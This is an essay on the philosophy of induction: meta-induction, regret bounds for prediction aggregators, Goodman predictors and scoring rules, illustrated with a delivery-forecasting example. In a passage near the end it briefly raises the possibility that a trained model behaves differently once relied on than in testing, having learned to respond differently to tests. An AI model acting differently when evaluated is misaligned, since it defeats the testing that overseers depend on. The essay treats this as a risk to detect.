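Their reply works if a computable process produces the events, since the forecasts on both machines then approach the same true probabilities. But Sterkenburg points out that, for any two versions of the mixture, there are sequences on which the forecasts never converge. And for any fixed body of data, however large, there are two machines that assign it very different probabilities. Adding scientific knowledge therefore reduces the problem only for someone who has already chosen a reasonable machine. A defender also cannot combine this reply with the proposal to use computable approximations, because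 two approximations need not agree even in the limit.

In *Hume's Problem*, Howson (2000) accepts that the prior has no independent justification. He thinks Hume was right that observations alone never support a conclusion about the unobserved. A sound inductive inference also needs an assumption that gives some possibilities more weight than others. In Howson's view, the laws of probability are a logic for such inferences. They determine what someone should conclude from a prior and some evidence, just as deductive logic determines what follows from premises without determining whether the premises are true.

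Suppose one manager starts by treating all sequences of deliveries as equally likely, while another uses Laplace's rule. After 200 late deliveries in a row, the first manager gives a probability of 0.5 that the next one will be late, and the second gives 0.995. By Howson's standard, both have reasoned correctly. That standard traces their disagreement to their starting assumptions, but it doesn't help the company decide which manager to follow.

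de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that Howson's position fails by its own standard. It requires a justification for updating by Bayes's rule that does not depend on justifying the prior, and de Canson argues that no such justification exists. One common argument for the rule illustrates the difficulty. It shows that people who plan to update by Bayes's rule expect to be more accurate than they would be with any other plan. But they calculate that expectation from their prior, so someone with no reason to trust the prior has little reason to trust the expectation.

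Bayesians often answer that enough evidence will overcome differences between priors, but Schurz gives two reasons why this is not always true. First, with some priors, such as the first manager's, a person never learns anything. Second, for any finite amount of evidence, some prior prevents learning from it. For example, a manager might give probability 0.999 to the sequence in which 200 late deliveries are followed by punctual ones forever, and 0.001 to the sequence in which every delivery is late. Both sequences fit the first 200 late deliveries equally well, so after those 200 the manager is still 99.9 per cent sure that the next delivery will be punctual.

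Schurz himself proposes admitting any prior to the pool, including priors hostile to induction. Each prior supplies a predictor, and the aggregator weighs these predictors by their success. Suppose the pool contains the two managers' priors with equal weights, the loss is logarithmic, and ten deliveries in a row are late. Laplace's rule gave this sequence a probability of 1/11, and the other prior gave it 1/1,024. Laplace's rule now has 98.9 per cent of the weight, and the combined probability of another late delivery is 0.91.

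A Bayesian can reply that Schurz has just chosen another prior. With logarithmic loss and a learning rate of 1, his aggregator is a Bayesian mixture whose prior is the average of the two managers' priors. A Bayesian mixture changes its weights during the game in the same way, so in this case the changing weights do not make his approach more flexible than ordinary Bayesian updating, although Schurz says they do.

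The two sides disagree mainly about what the weights mean. Howson takes them to express assumptions, and he thinks the forecast of 0.91 is only as good as those assumptions. He is right about the forecast, because a different pool or different starting weights would have produced a different number. Schurz treats the weights as part of a method with a regret bound that holds whether or not anyone believes them, and he is right that the comparison with the two managers needs no prior.

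### Immodest forecasters

To choose a prior by estimating how accurate each candidate will be, a forecaster needs probabilities, and those already depend on a prior. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, the philosopher David Lewis (1971) compared this to consulting consumer magazines that rank one another, where a reader has to know which magazine to trust before relying on its rankings.

Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He argued that stable trust requires immodesty, because someone who trusts a method that rates a rival more highly should follow its recommendation and switch. But immodesty is not sufficient. A fortune-teller who asks a crystal ball whether crystal gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "yes", also has an immodest method.

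Lewis then asked whether this requirement could select one of Carnap's inductive methods. If k of n deliveries have been late, these methods give the next delivery a probability of (k + λ/2)/(n + λ) of being late. A larger λ makes the forecast more cautious by keeping it closer to 1/2. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and setting it to 0 gives Reichenbach's straight rule.

Using a measure of squared error taken from Carnap, Lewis proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest for any given sample. When every case in the sample is the same, the only immodest method is the straight rule, which assigns probability 1 to the next delivery being late after a single late one. Lewis considered this clearly unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and suspected that the measure of accuracy was at fault.

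Spielman (1972) argued in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* that Lewis had set up the equations wrongly. Lewis (1974) describes the correction in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* as requiring that an estimate of accuracy ignore circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. Spielman proved that all of Carnap's methods are then immodest on any evidence, so requiring immodesty no longer leads to an absurd choice, but it doesn't help choose among those methods either.

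The same happens with any strictly proper loss, which only honest forecasts minimise in expectation. Under squared loss, someone who believes that a late delivery has probability p expects a forecast of q to lose

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p. The table shows the expected losses for forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5.

| Believed probability of "late" | Expected loss of forecasting 0.7 | Expected loss of forecasting 0.5 |
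|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Each forecaster expects the other to do worse by 0.04, so we can't choose between them by asking them to estimate their own accuracy. An AI system has the same problem if it grades its forecasts by its own probabilities.

A company could avoid this result with an improper loss, such as absolute loss, but that would reward exaggeration. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein uses a theorem by the statistician M. J. Schervish to argue that a rational agent who acts on forecasts will measure expected loss with a strictly proper rule. The right rule depends on the decisions the agent expects to face. For example, if booking an extra driver makes sense above a probability of 0.3, errors around 0.3 are the ones that matter. Squared loss suits an agent whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But under any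 strictly proper rule, every forecaster will still expect its own forecasts to do best.

These results hold only if each forecaster states a single probability. Some philosophers allow a range, such as 0.5 to 0.7, when the evidence is poor. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) draw on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for such forecasts, and propose a milder form of immodesty. The milder form makes self-assessment less one-sided, but it doesn't independently test accuracy.

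Immodesty applies to whole priors as well as to single forecasts. Under a strictly proper loss, Bayesians never expect to gain by exchanging their prior for another without new evidence, though they may expect to gain by seeing more evidence and updating the prior they already have.

In the extreme case, the manager who treats all sequences as equally likely has a total squared loss of 50 after 200 late deliveries in a row, while the colleague who uses Laplace's rule has a total of 0.64. Yet the first manager still gives the next delivery a 0.5 probability of being late, and so expects a loss of 0.25 on it, compared with 0.495 for the colleague. The manager would also expect to do worse by adopting Schurz's aggregator, which by now follows Laplace's rule almost completely. Schurz's argument therefore cannot persuade someone who is fully committed to this prior and cares only about expected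 loss, but it can persuade someone who is unsure which prior to trust, because the loss totals do not depend on either manager's expectations.

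## Which predictors should be compared?

Every regret bound compares an aggregator with the predictors in its pool, so a bound guarantees little if the pool is poorly chosen. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this choice by including every computable predictor, but nobody can run it. Schurz leaves the choice to forecasters. Critics have asked what happens if the pool is infinite or keeps growing, and whether any track record can distinguish an ordinary predictor from one that has made the same predictions so far but is about to diverge.

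### Infinite pools

Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume’s Problem?*, objected that meta-induction stops working when there are infinitely many predictors. To see why, suppose the pool has one predictor for every infinite sequence of late and punctual deliveries, and each predictor forecasts its own sequence whatever happens. An adversary using Putnam's construction can make the aggregator lose at least 0.5 every day. After 200 days the aggregator has an absolute loss of at least 100. The predictor whose sequence came up has lost nothing, so the regret rate never falls below 0.5.

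The failure is less complete if one can number the predictors, as when the pool contains only the sequences with finitely many late deliveries. Some predictor still matches the record perfectly after any number of days, so the regret relative to the best predictor so far can be as high as before. But if the starting weights add up to 1 and the learning rate falls over time, exponential weighting brings the regret rate relative to each particular predictor to zero. The aggregator just can't guarantee a date by which its regret rate will be small relative to all of them at once.

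Schurz answers that people can follow only finitely many methods at a time because their cognitive resources are limited. He makes the same point against the philosopher Shogenji, who had considered a pool with one method for every possible sequence. If people pick a finite number of these methods at random, all of them will almost certainly do much worse than induction in a world with regular patterns. For example, if every delivery were late for 200 days, an inductive predictor would be right almost every day, whereas the best of 1,000 random sequences would be right on about 123 days. Schurz grants that one of the sequences might happen to be right throughout, and that meta-induction would then follow it.

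This is a reasonable answer, but it only shows that the pool is finite on any given day. People can keep proposing new predictors forever.

### New predictors

Sterkenburg thinks the natural pool for Schurz's argument is the scientific method and its proposed alternatives. That pool is finite, so Arnold's objection does not apply to it. However, Sterkenburg argues in a follow-up paper that the justification needs a notion of optimality that allows the pool to expand. For example, the theorem for three delivery predictors compares the aggregator with only those three, so it does not cover a fourth that someone proposes on day 150.

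The company could restart its aggregator with four predictors, but the aggregator would lose what it had learned from the record. If the company restarted it every 50 days with four predictors, the bound on its regret rate would stay at 0.12 however long the system ran. An aggregator for a growing pool has to add new predictors without restarting.

Predictors that sometimes abstain provide a way to do this. Suppose a snow predictor forecasts only on snowy days, of which there were 12 in the past 200. It would be unfair to compare its average loss on those days with the weather predictor's average over all 200, because snowy days may be unusually hard or easy to forecast. In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, Chernov and Vovk (2009) instead compare the aggregator with each predictor only on the days when that predictor forecasts. They prove that, for a loss that is mixable with learning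 rate η, the aggregator's regret relative to each of N predictors on those days is at most (ln N)/η. With logarithmic loss and four predictors, the aggregator's total loss over the 12 snowy days is at most 1.39 more than the snow predictor's.

For logarithmic loss, the proof needs only one extra step, which is to treat a predictor as copying the aggregator's forecast whenever it abstains. Their losses on those days are then equal and cancel out of the regret, so the usual bound for the Bayesian mixture applies to the remaining days. In practice, the aggregator averages the forecasts it has and leaves an abstaining predictor's share of the total weight unchanged.

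Chernov and Vovk also allow each predictor to have its own loss function, provided that every loss is proper and mixable. This is useful when the company has bought predictors tuned to different losses. One aggregator can compete with all three delivery predictors under logarithmic and squared loss at the same time. Its regret is then at most 1.79 under logarithmic loss and 0.90 under squared loss, compared with 1.10 and 0.55 for aggregators that handle only one loss.

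### How fast a pool can grow

A newcomer is a predictor that abstained until it arrived. Suppose the aggregator reserves a starting weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th predictor to arrive. Under logarithmic loss, its regret relative to that predictor from the predictor's arrival onwards is at most ln(k(k + 1)), which is 3.0 for the fourth predictor and 13.8 for the thousandth.

The newcomer's record therefore starts on the day it arrives. No aggregator can guarantee a small regret if the record also includes the forecasts the newcomer would have made before then. On day 200, a programmer could write a predictor that reproduces the log of past deliveries and so has zero loss on them, but the aggregator cannot undo its own past losses. If the company can run a newcomer on old data, the results can still help it choose the newcomer's starting weight.

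Schurz's reply to Arnold and Sterkenburg, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the optimality theorem to pools whose size grows more slowly than exponentially. If m(n) is the number of predictors by round n, the bound on the regret rate for convex losses between 0 and 1 is of the order of √(ln m(n)/n). This bound tends to 0 exactly when ln m(n)/n does. That condition holds if the pool gains one predictor each round, or even n predictors in round n, but fails if the pool doubles each round.

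In his 2023 article, Schurz writes the condition as m(n)/e<sup>n</sup> tending to 0, which is too weak. A pool of e<sup>n/2</sup> predictors satisfies it, but ln m(n)/n then stays at one half, so his formula gives a bound of 1.25 on a regret rate that cannot exceed 1 anyway.

The theorem would be false under the printed condition. Suppose that after day 100 the pool gains 2<sup>100</sup> predictors, one for each possible sequence of outcomes over the next 100 days. An adversary can make the aggregator lose at least 50 in that time, while one of the new predictors loses nothing. The same can happen after day 200 with 2<sup>200</sup> new predictors, after day 400 with 2<sup>400</sup>, and so on. Each time, the aggregator falls behind one of the new predictors by at least a quarter of the number of days so far, even though m(n)/e<sup>n</sup> tends to 0. Schurz also describes the condition in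 words, as growth slower than exponential, and that version is correct.

Under the right condition, the theorem answers Sterkenburg's objection for any realistic rate of inventing new predictors. It does not help anyone who ignored a good predictor before it joined the pool, but no method of choosing among predictors could.

### Goodman predictors

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words support different predictions about emeralds after that time. Similarly, a Goodman predictor agrees with an ordinary inductive predictor up to a chosen time and disagrees with it afterwards.

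Suppose a twin of the weather predictor copies it for 200 days and, from day 201, reports one minus the weather predictor's probability. After day 200, the two have identical records. If the weather predictor then gives a late delivery a probability of 0.8, its twin gives it 0.2. An aggregator that weights predictors only by past success must weight the two equally if they started with equal weights. If they also hold nearly all the weight, it forecasts about 0.5.

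Shogenji used Goodman predictors to challenge Schurz's claim that object-induction has the best record. Schurz replies that his claim concerns methods people have used, such as astrology and divination, and that nobody has used a Goodman predictor. But he accepts that the problem is serious in theory, because someone could add Goodman predictors to the pool and calculate their past success.

Shogenji also proposed a solution, which is to include many Goodman predictors in the pool. Each will depart from induction at some future time, but only one departs tomorrow, and it would be arbitrary to admit that one and leave out the others. If the pool includes many of them, nearly all will agree with induction about tomorrow. With the weather predictor and 100 twins, one departing from induction on each of the next 100 days, the average forecast for tomorrow would be 0.794.

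Schurz objects that this works only if each predictor can switch only once. If a predictor can switch any number of times, there are 2<sup>100</sup> patterns of agreeing with the weather predictor or reversing it over the next 100 days. In half of them, the predictor reverses tomorrow's forecast, so the average forecast is 0.5 again. He is right that Shogenji's majority depends on the restriction to one switch, but the even split also depends on the choice to give every pattern the same weight. We cannot use the past record to choose between these two weightings.

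Shogenji also suggested penalising Goodman predictors for having an extra adjustable parameter, the date of the switch. Statisticians use such penalties, for example in Akaike's information criterion, because a curve with more adjustable parameters can fit accidental features of the data and then predict new data badly. Schurz points out that a future switch date cannot be adjusted to past data, since every such date fits equally well. Once someone fixes the date at day 201, the predictor has no adjustable parameter left to penalise. He adds that the criteria rely on inductive assumptions, for example about how errors are distributed. These are good objections to this particular penalty.

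### Excluding predictors for their complexity

Bakshi argues that Goodman predictors undermine the second step of Schurz's justification, which appeals to object-induction's track record. At any moment, many methods have exactly the same success rate as object-induction but will later make different predictions, some of them at the very next event. Bakshi concludes that even if the rest of Schurz's argument works, it justifies only the claim that we should use some method with this success rate, and not any particular one.

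One answer is to keep Goodman predictors out of the pool. In his 2019 book, Schurz defended this because they have greater algorithmic complexity, meaning that the shortest program for a Goodman predictor is longer than the one for its ordinary counterpart. Bakshi replies that leaving out the complex predictors amounts to giving them a weight of zero, and so to assuming that none of them will predict the true sequence perfectly. Schurz's argument was supposed to avoid inductive assumptions like this one. Excluding contrived methods because simple ones have done better in the past would also assume that the pattern will continue. Bakshi also notes that Schurz had rejected Goodman's own solution as circular.

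A company might exclude a predictor because it costs too much to run, without believing that it will fail. The regret bound would then not cover that predictor. But when the only effect of excluding the twin is to change tomorrow's forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, excluding it means choosing between two views of the future. Bakshi is right to call this an inductive assumption. The complexity measure does not remove the assumption either, because a program's length depends on the programming language.

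### Competing with sequences of switches

Schurz has another answer, which includes Goodman predictors in the comparison. A Goodman predictor follows one base predictor for a time and then switches to another. The number of possible switching sequences grows exponentially with the number of switches, so nobody could track the record of each one. But an aggregator can compete with all of them while tracking only the base predictors.

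Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth found an efficient way to do this. After each round, their aggregator multiplies each predictor's weight by exp(−η × its loss), as usual. In a common version, it then takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the N predictors. A predictor that has done badly for a long time therefore keeps a little weight, which can grow quickly if the predictor starts to do well.

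This has the same effect as exponential weighting over every possible sequence of switches. A sequence begins with one of the N predictors, which contributes a factor of 1/N to its starting weight. Each switch contributes α/N, and each day without a switch contributes at least 1 − α. The starting weight of a sequence with s switches in n rounds is therefore at least

(1/N) × (α/N)<sup>s</sup> × (1 − α)<sup>n−1−s</sup>.

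For a convex loss between 0 and 1, the regret relative to a sequence is at most −(1/η) times the logarithm of its starting weight, plus ηn/8. If α is s/(n − 1) and η has its best value, then

regret ≤ √((n/2) × [(s + 1) ln N + s ln((n − 1)/s) + s]).

When s is zero, one reads the last two terms as zero, and the formula gives the earlier bound of √(n ln N/2).

In the earlier example with two predictors, one is right for the first 500 days and the other for the next 500. Ordinary exponential weighting lost 500.5 in total. With η and α tuned for one switch, this aggregator loses about 26, and the bound on its loss relative to the perfect sequence of switches is 68.

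The table gives the bound on the regret rate for three base predictors.

| Number of switches | 200 days | 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.274 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.472 | 0.091 |
| One every 10 days | 0.472 | 0.469 |

There are about 240 billion ways to make five switches among three predictors in 200 days, but the aggregator has to run only the three predictors. The last row shows that the bound approaches zero only if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of days.

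No better aggregator could remove this limit. Suppose one base predictor always predicts "late", the other always predicts "punctual", and a fair coin decides each day's delivery. If sequences may switch predictors every four days, one of them uses the better predictor in every four-day block. Any aggregator's expected regret against that sequence is 0.75 per block, or about 0.19 per day, and this does not shrink over time. If sequences may switch every day, one of them is always right, and the problem of the infinite pool returns.

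*Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* applies this kind of result to Goodman's problem. It shows that an aggregator can remain optimal even if the world changes as a Goodman predictor predicts, as long as such changes become rare relative to elapsed time. But Bakshi asked what to forecast before anyone knows whether there will be a change.

### Whether low regret settles the next forecast

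An aggregator that competes with sequences of switches does issue a definite forecast for day 201. Suppose its base predictors are the weather predictor and a reversed version, which always reports one minus the weather predictor's probability. If the weather predictor has done much better for 200 days, it has most of the weight, so the aggregator's forecast is close to 0.8. The Goodman twin has an equally good record but less weight, because it switches to the reversed version on day 201 and each switch lowers a sequence's starting weight.

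But someone could choose different base predictors. One could be the Goodman twin, which follows the weather predictor until day 200 and the reversed version afterwards. The other could follow the reversed version until day 200 and the weather predictor afterwards. With these base predictors, the twin never switches, and the ordinary weather predictor has to switch after day 200. An aggregator using them would therefore forecast a probability close to 0.2.

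Both aggregators compete with the same set of sequences, and any sequence needs at most one more switch in one description than in the other. With α set to 1/199, an extra switch raises the bound on total regret under logarithmic loss by about 6, which becomes negligible per round in the long run. The two aggregators therefore have the same long-run guarantee, but they make nearly opposite forecasts for tomorrow. Low regret against Goodman predictors limits the loss from a wrong choice of base predictors, but the company can't use it to determine which choice is wrong.

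Something else has to favour the ordinary predictors. In his 2008 paper, Schurz followed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and set the problem aside by assuming that we describe events in qualitative terms. Sterkenburg calls this a weak response, since Goodman and others had found Carnap's proposal inadequate from the start. He suggests that meta-induction might instead support Goodman's idea that we should prefer "entrenched" regularities, meaning those people have successfully projected in the past. Sterkenburg calls this suggestion speculative and does not develop it.

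The rule that a record starts on arrival gives the suggestion some practical effect. Suppose the company has reserved a quarter of the starting weight for a fourth predictor, and the weather predictor has nearly all the rest of the weight on day 200, when someone proposes the Goodman twin. The twin enters with a quarter of the weight, and the combined forecast is 0.65. The forecast would be 0.5 if the company credited the twin with its hypothetical record and gave it the same starting weight as the weather predictor. A predictor invented after the fact therefore has less influence than one that has made real forecasts. But this does not answer a sceptic, who can suppose that the twin was in the pool from the first day.

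### Systems that generate their own predictors

An AI system that writes forecasting programs could add thousands of predictors to its pool overnight. The regret bound would change little, because doubling the pool adds ln 2, or 0.69, to ln N. For logarithmic loss, going from 1,000 to 2,000 equally weighted predictors raises the bound on total regret from 6.9 to 7.6. For absolute loss over 200 days, the bound on the regret rate rises from 0.131 to 0.138.

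Computation is a tighter limit. If each forecast takes one second of computing time, a million predictors need more than 11 days of computing time every evening. The system can run them in parallel or drop the ones with very little weight, but it can't tell whether a predictor it has dropped starts to do better. Competing with sequences that switch between predictors takes less computation, but those sequences can only include predictors the system already runs.

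Starting weights also matter. Suppose the system writes 1,000 variants of the contrarian predictor and gives all 1,002 predictors equal weight. The variants then dominate the first forecasts because there are so many of them, and the weather predictor's bound under logarithmic loss rises to 6.9. If the system instead divides the weight equally among the three kinds of predictor and then splits the contrarian third among the variants, that bound stays at 1.10.

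A system that tests candidate predictors on old data will also find some that did well by luck. If it generates a million predictors that guess "late" or "punctual" at random, the chance that at least one is right on all of the past 20 days is about 61 per cent. That predictor's perfect score is no evidence that it will be right on day 21. If the system scores new predictors only from when they are added, lucky results on old data don't increase their weight, but a good predictor then takes longer to gain weight.

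Goodman predictors have practical counterparts. A predictor may depend on a data feed that will end next month. A trained model may perform well in testing but differently once the company relies on it, because conditions have changed or because it has learned to respond differently to tests. Two models with the same test results can behave very differently afterwards, and no rule that uses only those results can tell them apart.

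After the change, the company can detect it from later scores, but how long it keeps relying on the failing model depends on the aggregator. In the example where the change comes after 500 days, ordinary exponential weighting lost about 491 in the second half, while the aggregator tuned to one switch lost about 22. Switching quickly helps when each failure does little harm and the company can score it promptly. It would not prevent one disastrous forecast on the first day after the change. To reduce that risk, the designers need evidence besides the scores. For example, they could inspect the program for a date or a feature of the test that alters its forecasts.

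## Does a good record justify trusting the leading predictor next time?

A low regret bound is a reason to use an aggregator, but it is not by itself a reason to rely on the predictor that the aggregator currently favours. Schurz's two-step argument has to justify that further inference to get from meta-induction to object-induction, and critics have challenged it on several grounds. Engineers face a version of the same problem whenever they stop comparing predictors and deploy the one with the best record so far.

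### Favouring and following

Suppose the pool has eight predictors. The weather predictor has 0.3 of the weight, and the seven others have 0.1 each. One evening the weather predictor puts the probability of a late delivery at 0.9, while every other predictor puts it at 0.2. The aggregator forecasts 0.41, which is closer to 0.2 because the seven others together have 0.7 of the weight. A company that copied the weather predictor that evening could not use the aggregator's guarantee to justify its choice.

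Sterkenburg concludes that the argument needs the stronger empirical premise that object-induction has outperformed its rivals by so much that the aggregator nearly copies it. The table shows how large a lead this takes under exponential weighting tuned for 200 days, if the seven rivals have the same total loss.

| Leader's share of the weight | Lead over each rival after 200 days | Lead per day |
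|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.8 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 6.7 | 0.034 |
| 0.95 | 17.0 | 0.085 |
| 0.99 | 22.7 | 0.113 |

A predictor with a small but lasting advantage eventually gets most of the weight. If it gains 0.02 a day on each rival, and the aggregator lowers its learning rate as Schurz recommends, it will have 95 per cent of the weight after about 3,600 days. Sterkenburg leaves open whether science has such an advantage over horoscopes and other nonscientific methods. Science plausibly has one in predicting eclipses, but probably not in predicting share prices.

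He adds that with a lead this large, all optimal aggregators would make roughly the same forecast. This is true of the standard weighting rules but not of every rule with a low regret bound, because a rule can make an arbitrary forecast on a single day and still meet such a bound.

### Justified for now

Even if the weather predictor has 95 per cent of the weight, Sterkenburg thinks the argument justifies following its forecast only for now. Always following it would be justified only if the aggregator kept favouring it. The predictor's record does not guarantee this, because a rival could start to predict much better tomorrow.

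He allows in a footnote that a large lead might extend the justification by some rounds, and for exponential weighting one can calculate how many. Suppose the weather predictor leads each rival by 17 points on day 200 and then, in the worst case, its lead over every rival shrinks by a full point each day. If the learning rate stays the same, the predictor still has 82 per cent of the weight after five days and just over half after ten. The company knows this on day 200 without assuming anything about deliveries, so it can plan to stay fairly close to the weather predictor for a few days, but not for a year.

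Sterkenburg considers even this limited result important, because much of the interest in Hume's problem comes from the question of whether to follow science or one of its rivals now. The result also gives the delivery company most of what it needs, since the company can consult the aggregator again every evening.

### Whether agreement transfers justification

The philosopher Leah Henderson denies that the argument justifies even tonight's forecast. She argues that getting from the aggregator to the weather predictor requires a further premise: if applying one method is justified in a situation, and a second method gives approximately the same result there, then applying the second is justified too. Her counterexample is a coin toss. Suppose careful scientific reasoning leads to the forecast "late", and we toss a coin to decide between "late" and "punctual" and get the same answer. Tossing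 the coin was still not a justified way to make the forecast, because the agreement was luck.

Henderson accepts that justification can pass from one method to another when there is good reason to expect them to agree. For example, a rough traffic model that leaves out minor roads might inherit some justification from a detailed one. But object-induction is not a rough version of meta-induction, because it relies on certain regularities in the world when it does well, whereas meta-induction does well by exploiting the successes of other methods.

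In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, Schurz (2023) grants that Henderson's premise is too strong to be plausible, but replies that his argument needs only a much weaker one. A suitable premise might require that the user can tell in advance, from the weights alone, that the forecasts will agree. If the weather predictor has 95 per cent of the weight, the aggregator's forecast must be within 0.05 of the weather predictor's, whatever any predictor reports. Nobody has such a guarantee before tossing a coin. But if a coin had earned 95 per cent of the weight through a long run of correct forecasts, the company should follow it, just as it should follow a clairvoyant with an excellent record.

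This weaker premise is enough to defend tonight's forecast but not the method behind it, because the aggregator's guarantee does not explain why rain should predict late deliveries. The company has a reason to forecast roughly what the weather predictor forecasts because the aggregator recommends it. A second company that used the weather predictor without scoring any rivals would not have that reason. Henderson's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that meta-induction justifies object-induction as a way of reasoning.

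### Which methods count as inductive?

To claim that object-induction has the best record, we must also be able to tell which methods are object-inductive. Bakshi calls this the identification problem. He argues that we can't solve it by looking only at domains where induction works, such as sunrises or the mass of electrons, and leaving out share prices, because we still wouldn't know which method in such a domain is the inductive one. Schurz and Thorn had suggested using Norton's material theory to identify it, but Bakshi rejects this because he thinks Norton's theory conflicts with theirs.

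Schurz says his account does not need a sharp definition, because there are clear cases of non-inductive methods, including counter-induction, blind guessing and supposed clairvoyance. Sterkenburg also sets the definition aside. He treats the scientific method as a single competitor and points out that the argument uses only that method's past success.

The contrarian predictor is hard to classify. It forecasts a reversal of the recent run, which sounds counter-inductive. But if its designer chose it because reversals usually followed runs in the log, it projects an observed pattern and is therefore inductive. Its forecasts are the same either way, so if it had the best record, we would have to decide whether that record counted for or against object-induction. If we called every successful method inductive, the claim that induction has the best record would be true by definition and would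 give us no reason to trust induction.

An aggregator scores each predictor separately, whatever its kind, so the identification problem does not affect it. The problem also matters little when comparing astronomy with astrology. It does affect the general conclusion that induction is justified, because that conclusion covers many methods whose classification is unclear. Goodman predictors have the same record as the leader but are about to make different predictions. Bakshi's objection based on them is more serious for a forecaster because it puts tomorrow's forecast in doubt.

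### From the next event to later ones

Schurz answered Sterkenburg in 2024 by distinguishing two meanings of "for now". The first is that the justification depends on present evidence and later evidence could overturn it. Schurz accepts this but sees no problem, since the same is true of every scientific theory. The second is that the justification covers only the next event. He considers this a genuine challenge, because the standard prediction game requires predicting only the next event.

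His solution is to extend the game to more distant events. The company could ask its predictors each evening about the delivery 30 days later and score them on those forecasts. A good record in this game would support using the leader for forecasts a month ahead, though next week's scores might still change the recommendation.

The regret theorems also apply to this game, but the scores arrive late. The company could handle the delay by running 30 separate aggregators, each used on every thirtieth day. This multiplies the bound on the regret rate by √30. For three predictors and 210 days, the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.28, so the company would need a much longer record for an equally strong guarantee.

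Schurz also wants to justify a general belief about events, which he states in terms of exchangeability. A probability distribution is exchangeable if changing the order of the events does not change their probability. Laplace's rule has this property. It gives the sequence late, punctual, late a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/12, and the sequence late, late, punctual a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. After either sequence, it puts the probability of a late delivery at 3/5. Given only those three deliveries, the probability is 3/5 for day 40 as well as for day 4. The contrarian predictor is not exchangeable, because it forecasts a higher probability of a late delivery when the punctual day came last.

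The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that holding exchangeable beliefs is equivalent to forecasting as if every delivery had the same fixed but unknown chance of being late, independent of the others. Exchangeability therefore assumes that a delivery's date makes no difference by itself, which is a simple form of the uniformity that Hume said nobody could prove.

Schurz argues that experience can justify this belief under three conditions:

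1. The aggregator's own forecasts are approximately exchangeable in every prediction game the forecaster has played.
2. The forecaster has played many such games, with different sequences and different distances between the evidence and the predicted event.
3. The pool contains a basic inductive rule, such as the straight rule, and for each possible outcome a constant predictor that always gives that outcome a high probability.

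The games need not take decades, because they can use past events, as long as nobody used those events to design the predictors. Climate scientists, for example, can test methods on past ice ages.

The constant predictors are included to detect change. Schurz considers a chance that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 fifty rounds from now. The straight rule would forecast the next few rounds well and rounds more than fifty away badly. If it were the only predictor in the pool, the aggregator would copy it at both distances, and the aggregator's forecasts would still look exchangeable. With the constant predictors in the pool, the aggregator forecasts about 0.1 for near events and 0.9 for distant ones, which shows that exchangeability fails.

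Schurz argues that if all three conditions hold, nobody can in practice match the aggregator's success with a method that isn't exchangeable. Someone who has to act on forecasts must then act as if events were exchangeable, and Schurz's optimality principle makes it rational to believe that they are. He applies the same reasoning to the success rates of predictors. This would give the company a justified belief about how reliable the weather predictor is, which the regret theorems alone cannot provide.

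The required record is longer than he suggests. He considers a pool of 100 predictors, a true chance of 0.7, and a rival whose forecasts are too high by 0.2 in 40 per cent of rounds. He calculates that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule has at least 11,638 times the rival's weight. But his proof contains an algebra error. Under squared loss, a forecast that misses the true chance by δ adds δ² to the expected loss, not the δ² + 2δp(1 − p) he uses. The corrected ratio is about 18. If all 99 other predictors were like this rival, the straight rule would have only about 16 per cent of the weight after 1,000 rounds, and would need about 6,200 rounds to reach 95 per cent. The error does not defeat the argument, but a company with 200 days of records is far from meeting the first condition.

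Rivals that differ from the straight rule only on sequences nobody has tested pose a harder problem. Schurz acknowledges that someone could keep designing them, and excludes them because they become too complicated to be worth including. Bakshi criticised the same move in the case of Goodman predictors, and it has the same weakness here. Schurz's reply shows that meta-induction can support forecasts well beyond the next event, but it supports a belief in exchangeability only for people who already have grounds to ignore such rivals.

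Schurz also concedes that track records can support only what he calls weak generalisations, which cover only periods for which people can test predictions. "All ravens are black" is usually meant this way, since a mutation could change their colour. Strong generalisations, such as "all salt dissolves in water", are meant to hold for ever. A strong generalisation and its weak counterpart have the same predictive success, so a track record gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Schurz thinks scientists accept the strong version because a law of nature would best explain the weak one, and he admits that this kind of inference needs a separate and more controversial defence. The company needs only weak generalisations, because it will make deliveries for a limited time.

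### Why induction has worked so well

Optimality alone does not explain why induction has been so successful. The simplest explanation is that the parts of the world where people have used it were fairly regular. The philosopher Igor Douven also wanted to explain why good inductive methods developed so quickly. He simulated communities of agents who forecast with Carnap's λ-rules and also learned from one another's opinions. An evolutionary algorithm kept the more accurate agents and varied their settings, and over time the communities became very successful at forecasting.

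The simulations use an environment where past frequencies help predict later ones. Douven thought Schurz's results justified assuming that the real world is similar. Sterkenburg (2021), in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, disagrees because an argument for following induction now does not show that the environment suits induction. He also thinks the simulations do not answer the explanatory question that Schurz's argument raises.

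Douven's account is most convincing as an explanation of the past. We know that many past environments were regular, and the simulations show how learners in them could come to use good settings for λ. But selection would just as readily have produced different settings in an irregular environment, so the account gives no independent reason to expect future environments to be regular. Schurz's argument about exchangeability is partly an attempt to supply that reason, and Douven's explanation can extend to the future only as far as that argument succeeds.

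### Freezing a predictor

Engineers often train and compare predictors, then install one and stop adjusting it. The regret bounds do not cover this, because they apply to an aggregator that keeps updating its weights. Any claim about a frozen predictor's future loss requires an assumption about future data.

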